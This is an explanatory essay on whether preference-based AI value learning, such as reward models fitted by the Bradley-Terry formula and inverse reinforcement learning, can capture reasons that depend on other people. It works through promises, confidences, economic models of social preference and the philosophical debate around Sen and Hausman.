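# Can preference-based value learning represent reasons that depend on other people?

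## How values are learned from choices, and what it means for a reason to depend on other people

Preference-based value learning is a family of artificial intelligence (AI) methods that infer what people value from their choices. Nobody has a formula for what makes an answer helpful or advice considerate, so developers cannot program a computer to maximise these qualities directly. But people can usually tell which of two answers is better, and they act on their values every day without stating them. Developers therefore collect people's choices, fit a numerical score to them, and train an AI system to score highly. Much of the manner of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude comes from this procedure.

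Preference-based value learning methods mostly gather choices from one person at a time. Many of the reasons behind those choices involve other people, such as a promise, an agreement, or the fact that everyone else is queuing. People disagree about whether a score fitted to individual choices can capture such reasons, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where the score comes from.

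### From a choice between two answers to a score

The best-known way to learn values from choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A developer starts with a language model that can already answer questions. The model writes two responses, A and B, to the same prompt x, which consists of the user's message and any earlier conversation. A paid rater reads both and picks the better one. The developer repeats this thousands of times with many raters. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe much of the field copied, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

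Next the developer has to turn the choices into numbers. A reward model is a function r, fitted to human comparisons, that gives each response a number meant to track how good it is. What connects the numbers to the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one response's reward is higher by one point, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by three points, to 95%. In the original version of the formula, each item has a positive "strength" p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Setting p = e^r for each item makes the two versions equivalent.

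Fitting r is a matter of maximum likelihood, which means looking for the function that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. For every comparison the computer works out a penalty,

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

and adjusts r to bring the average penalty down. If r already puts the chosen response two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13. If r has it two points behind, the penalty is 2.13, so the mistakes do most of the teaching. In practice r is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. It reads the whole prompt along with the response, so in principle anything written in the prompt can move the score.

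The Bradley-Terry model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A reward of 7 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparisons made within single prompts don't determine how a good answer to one question ranks against a good answer to another. The same text treats the model, which much training has relied on, as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful because it yields a simple loss.

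Last, the developer trains the language model itself. It answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, the developer also penalises the model for straying too far from where it began:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

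Here π is the trained model's probability distribution over responses y, π_ref is the starting model's distribution, KL measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, but the best known of them, direct preference optimisation, still relies on the Bradley-Terry formula.

### From behaviour to a reward

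Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, starts from what people do and needs no rater. The task is to find the reward function that best explains observed behaviour, and this takes some assumption about how rational the behaviour is. Somebody who always picked the best option would reveal a ranking straight away. Real people slip, dither and change their minds. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common assumption in the field, Boltzmann rationality:

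P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The chance of choosing option c grows exponentially with its expected utility, E[U(c)]. The number β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for their goals. When β is zero the choices are random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option. With two options and β = 1, the rule reduces to σ(U(A) − U(B)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. IRL usually calculates the utility of a whole course of action by adding up a reward for each step. Lambert remarks that reward modelling and IRL address the same underlying problem, but researchers mostly treat them as separate fields because the implementations differ so much.

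Suppose a woman walks to the station every morning. Cutting across a neighbour's lawn would save her two minutes, and she does it about one morning in ten. With β at 1, those nine-to-one odds mean that the longer route's utility is higher by ln 9, or roughly 2.2 units, even after counting the lost time. An IRL program fitted to her choices would assign negative utility to stepping on the grass. The number would be the same whether she hates wet shoes or respects the neighbour's property. But these explanations predict different behaviour if the neighbour waves her across one morning, because permission would remove the concern about property but not the one about wet shoes.

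### What human comparisons still do in 2026

RLHF in this plain form is a recipe from 2022. Lambert now describes it as one component of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text. A growing share of the computing goes to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and code. Models also now do much of the judging that people used to do, partly because they are cheaper. Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias.

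AI feedback often relies on a constitution, a document that sets out principles for the model's conduct. In the original procedure, a judging model reads a prompt, two responses and some of the principles, then picks the response that fits the principles better. The resulting pairs are used in training the same way as pairs judged by people. A rubric is more specific than a constitution. It is a checklist that a model uses to grade the answer to a single prompt. One item might be that the reply names exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture.

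Human comparisons are still used, though. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it describes the aim of post-training as behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution. When Anthropic published a new version of that constitution in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. According to a 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Claude misbehaved less often in tests because of training on documents in keeping with the constitution, training on model answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings, though the post does not name human comparisons among these steps.

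No leading AI company publishes its full training recipe, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much weight human comparisons carry. Lambert reports that the industry still sees human data as a substantial advantage over competitors, and that NVIDIA mixes human comparisons with AI feedback for its own models.

For socially dependent reasons, the written constitution matters more than the switch from a human rater to an AI judge. If the developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to the judge's choices, the mathematics is the same as for human choices. But the developer can write in the constitution that things told in confidence should be protected, and why, whereas a comparison records only which answer was chosen.

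### Five kinds of reason

A socially dependent reason is a consideration whose force changes with what other people want, expect, do, have agreed to, or are to the person deciding. There are at least five kinds:

- Concern for others: a father skips the match because his daughter is ill and wants company.
- Norms that others follow: a passenger goes to the back of the line because everyone else is queuing.
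- Roles and relationships: a nurse owes her patient a frank answer that a stranger on the bus does not owe him.
- Claims, such as promises and consent: a man spends Saturday carrying boxes because he told a friend he would.
- Reasons a group has as a group: a search party has to cover the whole valley, so one member takes the north slope, where nobody expects to find anything.

In each case the reason changes when the social fact changes, even if nothing else does. If the friend calls to say he has hired movers, there is no longer a reason to spend Saturday helping him. If the other passengers stop queuing, waiting at the back achieves nothing.

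The definition is deliberately broad, and it includes some cases that pose no problem for preference-based learning. A driver in Britain keeps to the left because other drivers do, and a reward function can treat the other cars as one more fact about the road. Tan and colleagues draw a useful distinction between instrumental and constitutive influence. The influence of other people is merely instrumental when, for example, somebody follows a norm because it is convenient. Their examples of constitutive influence are a parent's concern for a child's well-being and a feminist's desire to uphold a norm of equality. The parent's concern would not exist without the child's welfare as its object. Most of the argument is about constitutive cases.

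Even these kinds of reasons differ in how easily they can be expressed as numbers. Concern for others is the easiest, because one can write the father's utility as his own enjoyment plus some weight times his daughter's utility. Tan and colleagues point to several models of this kind. Group reasons seem the hardest, because the searcher on the north slope may have no reason to be there that makes sense apart from the party's plan.

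### The confidence case

Suppose a colleague told a user in confidence that he will need surgery in the spring. Their manager is now drawing up the spring schedule, and the user asks an AI assistant whether she should tell the manager. Response A says yes and suggests tactful wording. Response B tells her to keep it to herself and encourage the colleague to raise it.

If he asked her not to repeat it, B is the better answer. If he has since told her she can pass it on, A is better because he is spared a conversation he was dreading and the manager can plan. In the notation above, r(x,A) − r(x,B) should be negative when the prompt includes his request for secrecy and positive when it includes his permission.

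What makes the case useful is how little else has to change. She would say the same words to the same manager, and the schedule would improve by the same amount. The difference is that he has released her from something she owed him. One could object that consent matters only through its effects, because a betrayed colleague gets hurt. So stipulate that he will never find out. Many people would still call B the better answer where he has not agreed, and it is not obvious what outcome they could be pointing to, unless the breach of confidence itself counts as one. (Whether it may count as one turns out to matter a good deal.)

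Other kinds of reason matter too. The duty is stricter if she is his doctor as well as a friend at work, and probably weaker if everyone in the office routinely shares this sort of news and he knows it.

### Four things "atomistic" can mean

Critics often call preference-based methods atomistic, meaning that they treat each person's preferences as complete and meaningful apart from other people. The word combines four claims, any one of which can be true of a method while the others are false.

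The complaint mostly fails if it means that preferences are only about oneself. Tan and colleagues observe that rational choice theory typically understands preferences as judgments about which outcomes would be best for the person alone, and that work on AI alignment has often aimed at preferences of this kind. But neither r nor U restricts whose interests may count. A rater can pick response B purely for the colleague's sake, which makes her preference other-regarding. RLHF also doesn't usually ask raters which response would benefit them most. As Tan and colleagues also point out, raters typically judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless.

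It can also mean that preferences are fixed independently of other people, which is a claim about where preferences come from and has little to do with what they are about. A man may care only about his own coat and still want whichever coat his neighbours are wearing. A lifelong donor to famine relief may have entirely generous preferences that nobody could change. The complaint is stronger when read this way. Tan and colleagues hold that most alignment methods treat the preferences they collect as independent of other agents' preferences and of social norms. They accept this as reasonable for short interactions that can be separated from their wider social setting. The confidence case is hard to separate in this way, because what the user should prefer depends on what the colleague says. A reward model can take his answer into account if it is in the prompt, but a ranking of A and B that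 is recorded once and then reused stays the same whatever he says.

Data collection is also atomistic in a procedural sense. A rater typically compares two responses alone, without hearing other raters' reasons or being able to ask them questions. But the isolation is not complete. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert describes the pages of guidance that OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters on ranking answers as helpful, truthful and harmless, so those raters had a shared standard before they chose. He lists as an open question whether raters follow such instructions or their own values.

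Finally, the word can refer to combining many people's choices into one score by a kind of counting. If 75 of 100 raters choose B over A for the same prompt, the best fit puts B ahead by ln 3, about 1.1 points. A single rater who judged the pair 100 times, wavered, and chose B 75 times would produce the same figure. The fitted reward therefore doesn't distinguish firm disagreement between people from one person's hesitation. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling comparisons from many evaluators gives a single score that depends on which comparisons the developer sampled, how the model treats the labels and what loss the training minimises. The score is therefore not a neutral "human preference". This sense of the word accurately describes ordinary RLHF, whether or not the other three do.

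### Where the disagreement lies

A reward function can express some socially dependent reasons, but it is less clear that it can express all of them. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model limits RLHF to preferences that a single number per response can represent. Those preferences have to be transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The confidence case fits within that limit, provided the prompt mentions consent. Promises may be harder to represent because they tie what somebody should do today to what she said last week. Tan and colleagues argue that standard reward functions, which score one moment at a time, cannot easily express the desire to keep a promise unless the designer includes the relevant history in the description of the present.

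Even if a function that gets every case right exists, the data may not identify it. The mornings on which the woman avoids the lawn are explained equally well by a wish to keep her shoes dry and by respect for property. Comparisons can leave the same ambiguity, for instance when facts that shaped a rater's choice are missing from the training data, which is known as hidden context. It is partly an empirical question how much of this ambiguity better data could remove.

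Even if a reward model predicted each person's choices perfectly, it would remain open whether AI systems should aim at individual preferences. Tan and colleagues call the view that they should the "preferentist" approach, and argue that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social roles. In the confidence case, the assistant might know exactly what the user would prefer to do with the secret, but the colleague would still have a say in it.

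## The view that preferences can include any reason

A man who has promised to spend Saturday carrying boxes for a friend may say on Friday that he would prefer to watch football but has to help. An economist would say that he preferred carrying boxes, because he did that when he could have watched football.

The best defence of preference-based learning depends on what "preference" means. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference* (2005), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists should use the word only for a person's ranking of the options once they have taken everything that matters to them into account. The man's love of football counts towards his ranking, but so do the promise and his worry that the friend will hurt his back. On Friday he was talking about only one of these considerations.

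Hausman's argument starts from the job that preferences do. Economists explain a choice by combining what a person prefers with what they believe and which options they have. That only works if preferences contain everything else that bears on the choice. Suppose an economist leaves the promise out. The man likes football more than boxes and knows the match is on, so the theory predicts that he will stay at home, and he doesn't. The economist now needs a second force called duty, plus some rule for when duty wins. Hausman would put the promise inside the ranking and then study how people arrive at their rankings. On this account commitment, Amartya Sen's term for acting on a principle and not for one's own advantage, is one of the things that shape a preference, so it can't run against preference. (Elizabeth Anderson replies that people who act on a shared reason are not satisfying a preference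 at all.)

Hausman accepts that a preference, defined this way, is no evidence of benefit to the person who holds it. The man's preference for carrying boxes, for example, doesn't show that he is better off carrying them. If a developer fits a reward model to rankings of this kind, a high score doesn't mean that a response benefits the user. This is an advantage in the confidence case, since the user may get nothing out of keeping her colleague's secret.

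Turning such a ranking into numbers is easy. If a person can rank every option on a finite list, with no cycles in their preferences, we can give the worst option a 1, the next a 2, and so on, with equal numbers for ties. The result is a utility function. Building it doesn't require knowing why the person ranked carrying boxes above football, so the same procedure works for selfish and dutiful rankings.

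If preferences can include any reason, then "people act on their preferences" is close to true by definition. The general framework does seem empty in that sense, but a particular utility function makes predictions that can be wrong. For decades, economists have written utility functions that include social preferences.

### How economists write social concern into utility

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed one of the best-known formulas. Their idea, inequity aversion, is that some people dislike unequal outcomes and will pay to reduce them. For two people with payoffs x₁ and x₂, the first person's utility is

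U₁ = x₁ − α · max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β · max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The α term applies when she is behind and the β term when she is ahead. If β is 0.5 and she is ahead, she is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other person. If α is 4 and she is behind, she will give up a dollar to take $1.25 away from the other person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α, so being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead.

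The formula explains behaviour that self-interest doesn't. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive offer, but in experiments people often reject low offers, and most proposers offer between 40% and 50%. Under the formula, a responder offered a share s below one half gets a utility of s − α(1 − 2s) from accepting and zero from rejecting, so she rejects any share below α / (1 + 2α). If α is 1, she rejects offers of less than a third of the money.

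A different formula comes from Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). Here utility is a weighted average of the two payoffs:

U₁ = (1 − w) · x₁ + w · x₂

The weight w equals ρ when she is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it drops by a further amount θ if the other person has behaved badly. This differs from inequity aversion. Suppose Anna has £4 and can raise Ben's payoff from £5 to £10 at no cost to herself. Her utility falls by 5α under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, because the gap has grown, but rises by 5σ under Charness and Rabin's, provided σ is positive. Charness and Rabin's experiments favour their formula. Subjects cared more about raising everyone's payoffs, especially low ones, than about closing gaps, and they became less willing to sacrifice for people who were themselves unwilling to sacrifice.

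Both formulas count the other person's money. But people who care about someone usually care about how that person's life is going, which includes whoever *they* care about. Recursive utilities handle this by putting one person's utility inside another's:

Uᵢ = rᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · Uⱼ

Here rᵢ is person i's own reward and wᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to j's utility. If Nina puts a weight of 0.5 on her sister's utility, and the sister puts 0.6 on her baby's, then Nina gives the baby's reward a weight of 0.3 without having any separate attitude to the baby. With only two people, solving the pair of equations gives U₁ = (r₁ + w₁₂ · r₂) / (1 − w₁₂ · w₂₁). As long as the product of the weights is below 1, this ranks outcomes exactly as r₁ + w₁₂ · r₂ does, so the recursion doesn't change person 1's ranking.

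Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) use recursive utilities to model how people learn morality. They treat a moral theory as a set of weights on abstract principles for valuing other people, which lets a learner work out from a few noisy examples how to treat somebody new. For example, a principle about family would set the weights for a cousin the learner has never met. This is one way roles and relationships can enter a utility function, since a nurse's weight wᵢⱼ can be larger for a patient than for a stranger. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* offers another account of where the weights come from, in which people adjust the weight they give each stakeholder according to whether considering that stakeholder turned out better or worse than expected.

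None of these formulas has room for what people think of each other, apart from the crude θ for bad behaviour. Psychological game theory fills the gap by letting utility depend on beliefs. In Matthew Rabin's 1993 theory, as Fehr and Schmidt describe it, people want to be nice to those who treat them fairly and to punish those who hurt them, and they judge an action by the intention behind it. His formula is

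U₁ = π₁ + k̃₂ · (1 + k₁)

where π₁ is the first player's material payoff, k₁ is her kindness to the second player, and k̃₂ is how kind she believes he is being to her. Kindness is positive when one player gives the other more than a fair payoff and negative when he gives less. If she thinks he is being kind, her utility rises when she is kind back. If she thinks he is being hostile, it rises when she is unkind. She isn't angling for later favours. As *Why social preferences matter* stresses, reciprocity of this sort occurs even when nobody can expect a material gain from it. The theory is hard to apply, though. Fehr and Schmidt left intentions out of their own model partly because Rabin's covers only two-person games.

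Guilt works in a similar way. In the simplest version of a formula from the economists Battigalli and Dufwenberg,

U₁ = π₁ − θ · max(0, what the other person expected to get − what he got)

with θ now measuring how prone someone is to guilt. Say the man gets 6 units of pleasure from the football and none from carrying boxes, and his friend expects help worth 10. Staying at home gives the man 6 − 10θ, so he goes to help if θ is above 0.6. If the friend expects nothing, the guilt term is zero and he watches the match.

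That comes close to capturing a promise, but the formula depends on the friend's expectations rather than on the promise itself. A friend who has learned to expect nothing is still owed the help. A defender would add a term that penalises breaking one's word, whatever anybody expected. Such a term has precedent, since the literature that Fehr and Schmidt (2006) surveyed already included preferences for honesty.

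### Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of self-interest leading people into a bad outcome, so it is a good test of what these terms do. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player always does better by defecting, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects.

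If a player puts weight w on the other player's payoff, her utility is her own payoff plus w times his. If he cooperates, she gets 2 + 2w from cooperating and 3 from defecting. If he defects, she gets 3w from cooperating and 1 + w from defecting. In both cases she strictly prefers to cooperate when w > 0.5 and is indifferent when w = 0.5, so cooperation is a best reply to either move when w ≥ 0.5.

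The other formulas give different players:

| Utility function | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff plus w times the other's | Cooperate if w ≥ 1/2 | Cooperate if w ≥ 1/2 |
| Inequity aversion | Cooperate if β ≥ 1/3 | Defect |
| Conditional welfare weights | Cooperate if ρ ≥ 1/3 | Cooperate if σ ≥ 1/3 |

(The threshold in the last row is a third because those weights add up to one, and the ratio of a third to two thirds is the same as that of a half to one.) The inequity-averse player is a conditional cooperator, who does her part if others do theirs. Her behavior looks a lot like following a norm, and it comes only from a dislike of unequal payoffs.

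Players with w above one half are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma in terms of utility, because they no longer prefer to defect. A game theorist might raise this as an objection, but it is a weak one, because defenders of this view only want to show that someone can cooperate in a situation with those *material* payoffs while maximising an ordinary utility function.

### Estimating the weights

Formulas like these would be of limited use for value learning if researchers always had to guess the weights. An early attempt to estimate them with IRL came from traffic. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how a person weighs their own outcomes against someone else's as an angle φ:

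g = cos φ · r_self + sin φ · r_other

An angle of 0° is pure self-interest, 45° gives both people equal weight, and 90° is pure altruism. A driver at −45° wants to do better than the other driver. The prisoner's dilemma threshold of one half corresponds to about 27°.

The researchers studied 92 merges from an on-ramp into congested traffic, using recordings of drivers on US Highway 101. They also learned the reward functions from these recordings. For each merge, they predicted the cars' paths under various angles and favoured the angles whose predictions were closest to the driver's actual path. Their baseline treated the other cars as moving obstacles that stay in lane. A game-theoretic model with purely selfish drivers had 5% less squared error in predicted position than the baseline. Fitting the best fixed angle to each interaction brought the reduction to 18%, and re-estimating the angle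 during the merge brought it to 25%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the social weight, which cut the error by about a fifth relative to the selfish game-theoretic model. The estimated angles were also more competitive for merging drivers than for drivers already in the lane.

It is less clear that φ measures concern for anyone. In one merge, the estimate for the car in the main lane went from selfish to more prosocial as the car dropped back to open a gap, then back to selfish when the gap closed, all within seconds. People's attitudes to strangers presumably don't change that fast. The angle may be closer to a description of the manoeuvre, or the driver may have been following the custom of letting one car in. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) still treats social value orientation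 as a hidden parameter of each driver's reward, and averages over all the neighbouring cars. But *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) reported that the field still had no measure of social preference that worked across different traffic scenarios.

Under more controlled laboratory conditions, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had 73 students play a game in which one person chooses between two allocations of points and the other has no say. The computer drew each payoff at random from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different choices. The students alternated between choosing and predicting what somebody else would choose, with about 120 responses each. The researchers then compared 526 utility functions. The best one had separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other's payoff, envy (being behind) and guilt (being ahead), along with three exponents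 that let the effect of a payoff grow more or less than proportionally.

On average, the choosers put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff and 0.05 on the other person's. Guilt had a weight of 0.26 and envy only 0.02, which reverses Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people mind being behind more than being ahead. Stanley and colleagues also report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's, but this figure comes from only 30 participants. The calculation left out everyone with a negative weight on either payoff, and a third of the choosers had a negative weight on the other person's. The students also knew they might meet again, so some of the kindness could have been strategic.

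Of the 526 formulas, the classic ones did rather badly. Charness and Rabin's ranked 268th (in a version without the penalty for bad behaviour) and Fehr and Schmidt's ranked 292nd. This counts against those formulas, but it does little to weaken the view that a utility function can include social concern, since the top-ranked formula is also a utility function with social terms.

In a companion experiment, 83 people watched four computer players with fixed preferences and predicted their next choices. The researchers modelled each observer as holding a range of beliefs about a player's weights and updating it after every choice. This model fitted the predictions far better than more than 15,000 alternatives in which observers sort others into a few types such as "selfish" or "competitive". It scored 5,811 (lower is better), compared with about 8,470 for the best alternative and 13,272 for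 random guessing. So people seem to infer each other's social weights in a way similar to IRL. However, Stanley and colleagues designed the game to exclude intentions, reciprocity and social norms, so it covers only concern about who gets what.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026), Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose gave artificial agents social utility functions and studied what they did, the reverse of learning preferences from behaviour. They tuned the social weights on trial runs, so the study is not evidence that anyone can infer such weights from behaviour. The agents do infer how others are faring. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, applies that prediction to what it sees happen to another agent, and feeds the result into a social term such as inequity aversion or a weight on the others' average outcome.

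In one of the games, Escape Room, three of five agents have to pull a lever and lose 1 unit of reward each so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Ordinary selfish learners never pulled the lever and earned nothing, while the best of the new agents reached the highest possible total, 17. In Clean Up, agents have to clean a river to keep apples growing for everyone. The most productive group, which harvested 1,530 apples, consisted of agents that could see the others' true rewards and cared about the average. However, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ended up with nothing. Inequity-averse agents using their own estimates harvested about 12% less, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. In a third game, Commons Harvest, agents with access to the true rewards produced more than those using estimates.

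A social term can thus get software to cooperate, and the choice of term affects which agents bear the burden. But an agent that judges others by its own reward can misjudge what they value. When the researchers made apples worth twice as much to two of the five agents in Clean Up, those two still ate about as many as the others. Agents that saw the true rewards did not divide the apples any better.

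### What a reward model can read

In all the examples so far, somebody had to think of a motive and write a term for it. With language models, nobody has to do this, because the reward model takes the whole prompt as input and can respond to any social fact in it. In AI alignment, this is probably the best argument for the view.

In the confidence case, suppose r scores response B (keep it to yourself) two points higher than response A (tell the manager) when the colleague wants secrecy, and two points lower when he has given permission. The Bradley-Terry model then predicts that 88% of raters choose B in the first situation and 88% choose A in the second. These predictions don't conflict because the model only compares responses to the same prompt. If the score depended on the response alone, the difference between A and B would be the same in both situations. If the situations were equally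 common, the best fit would then score A and B equally.

The same method works for any finite list of prompts and any ranking of the possible responses to each. Numbering the responses within each prompt from worst to best, as with the man's Saturday, gives a single function r that reproduces all the rankings. One prompt can mention that the user is a nurse, another that everyone else is queuing, and a third that the search party has assigned her the north slope. Tan and colleagues also raise a difficulty about promises, which is that standard reward functions score one moment at a time. For a chatbot, much of this difficulty disappears because the conversation is the history, and the reward model takes the whole conversation as input.

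The defenders claim at this stage only that the mathematics doesn't rule out social reasons. They seem to be right, at least for any reason that shows up as a ranking of responses once the relevant facts are in the prompt. A fair objection is that the numbering trick describes a lookup table, which doesn't understand promises. But a real reward model is usually a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including many accounts of broken promises and betrayed confidences, so it has a reasonable chance of treating a new promise like the ones in its training data.

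### Expressing a reason and learning it

Defenders of this view have to concede that if r can represent any pattern of rankings, it can also represent the wrong ones. Some functions respond to the colleague's permission, while others ignore it or respond to how cheerful he sounds. So showing that a good function exists doesn't show that training will find it.

Stanley and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem in an experiment with computer players. One option gave the chooser 4 points more than the alternative and the other person 2 points more. The utilitarian, selfish, and competitive players all took it, so an observer would learn almost nothing from that choice about which of the three made it. Adding terms to the utility function didn't help. When the researchers simulated players with known weights and tried to recover those weights from 60 choices each, the correlation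 between true and estimated values was 0.97 for a function with one parameter, 0.63 for the winning function with seven, and 0.44 for one with nine.

Those figures don't carry over directly to a reward model, which needs correct scores rather than correct individual parameters, but the ambiguity of the choices does. Suppose that in every training prompt about a secret, the owner wanted it kept. A reward function that protects secrets until their owner gives permission and one that protects them forever would then predict the same choices and receive the same training penalty. To tell them apart, the developer needs comparisons in which the owner has given permission to share the secret.

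## The view that acting on shared reasons is not satisfying a preference

A reward model that always got the confidence case right would predict what the user does but not explain why. Since the 1970s, some philosophers and economists have argued that a person who keeps a confidence, votes, or takes the north slope is acting on a reason she shares with other people or owes to them. They think that calling this a preference gets the explanation backwards.

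### Sympathy and commitment

The argument begins with *Rational Fools* (1977), in which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objects to a definition of self-interest that nobody can act against. Under this definition, someone who picks x when she could have had y has "revealed" a preference for x, and her utility is just a number attached to that preference. In this "enchanted world of definitions", as Sen calls it, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximise her own utility, whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant.

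To say more about motives, Sen separated sympathy from commitment. A person feels sympathy when other people's fortunes affect her own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. If knowing about the torture of others makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If knowing about it doesn't make you feel any worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sympathy fits easily into utility functions that put a weight on other people's utility. Commitment, in Sen's words, "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare".

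Welfare is a poor test of the difference, though. The man who carries boxes because he promised may enjoy his Saturday, and may expect to. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen’s concept of sympathy*, argues that commitment depends on the reason a person acts on, regardless of how the action affects her welfare. He also argues that someone acting from sympathy may expect to feel better after helping a friend without helping in order to feel better.

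None of this troubles Hausman much, since his all-things-considered rankings already have room for commitment in this sense.

Sen also complained that economists expect a single ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is good for her and what she thinks she ought to do. He proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Three options can be ordered in six ways, and a person's moral view can rank those six orders. *Amartya Sen's commitments* gives the example of someone who prefers the lamb but wishes he preferred the vegetarian dish, and who may order the vegetarian dish for that reason.

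Sen's remark about evidence may matter more for value learning. He thought that researchers could not learn how important commitment is just by watching what people choose, and would also need introspection and discussion. A dataset of comparisons contains only the choices. A developer who also asked raters to explain their choices would have some of the evidence Sen had in mind, although people aren't always reliable about their own motives.

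### Acting within limits

In a 1997 paper, *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen moved from welfare to goals. A person may pursue her goals only within limits that she accepts because of a rule, a role or somebody else's claim. If S is the set of options in front of her, and K(S) is the part of it that she treats as permissible, she will

maximise U(x) over the options x in K(S).

In the confidence case, telling the manager might serve every goal the user has, including her colleague's recovery. She leaves that option out of K(S) because he asked her not to tell, then chooses the best remaining option, perhaps offering to swap some shifts herself.

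An economist can reproduce her choice without K by subtracting an enormous penalty from U for every option that is off limits. Sen discussed such "as if" functions in the same paper, and held that a formula can match a person's choices without describing what she is trying to do.

In *Why Exactly Is Commitment Important for Rationality?* (2005), Amartya Sen argued that people can follow rules that go beyond the pursuit of their own goals, even if those goals include concern for others. He gives an example in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). You are enjoying the sun in the window seat of a plane when the man next to you asks you to lower the shade so he can see his screen to play a computer game. You think the game is silly, and his playing it is not one of your goals, but you lower the shade anyway.

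The philosopher Philip Pettit disagrees in *Construing Sen on Commitment* (2005). He accepts that a commitment can change a person's goals, but he can't make sense of the idea that it pushes her goals aside. He thinks that doing something intentionally means doing it for the sake of some goal, given what you believe. So on the plane you did have a goal, which was to do what your neighbour asked.

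Hans Bernhard Schmid took Sen's side in a journal's *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005), where Pettit's and Hausman's papers also appeared. He replies that the objection works only for individual goals, and that people also have shared goals, which don't reduce to a set of individual ones.

Pettit seems to be right about the plane. Doing what someone asked is a goal, though a rather thin one, and the two passengers have no joint project to which Schmid's reply could apply. The search party is a better example for Schmid. The woman on the north slope doesn't expect to find anyone there and hardly wants to search it for its own sake; she is searching it because the others are searching the valley.

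### Anderson's argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson had already built an argument around groups, in *Unstrapping the Straitjacket of "Preference"* (2001), a commentary on Sen's work.

She starts with the prisoner's dilemma. Enough altruism leads both players to cooperate, but only because it changes the game. Altruism doesn't explain how people could cooperate in a game where each would still do better, by her own standards, by defecting.

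Anderson then considers a much larger group, the voters in a national election. A single vote almost never decides the result, so a selfish person has no reason to queue to vote. According to Anderson, an altruist has hardly any more reason to, since one vote does next to nothing for anyone.

That step is too quick. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan, in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), point out that as the electorate grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote shrinks, but the number of people who stand to benefit grows. Ignoring her own share of the benefit, an altruist's expected gain from voting is

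p · w · N · b

where p is the chance that her vote decides the election, N is the population, b is the average benefit per person if the better candidate wins, and w is how much she cares about a stranger's benefit relative to her own. In a close race p is roughly proportional to one over the number of voters, so p · N is about the same for a town as for a country. Suppose p is one in ten million, N is 300 million, b is worth $50 and w is 0.1. Voting is then worth $150 to her, which easily justifies half an hour in a queue. For a selfish voter it is worth five millionths of a dollar.

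But this argument only works if the race is close. If pollsters expect a 70–30 split, give or take three points, p becomes so small that the altruist's gain is far less than a cent. Turnout tends to be lower in one-sided elections, which fits the calculation, but plenty of people still vote in them.

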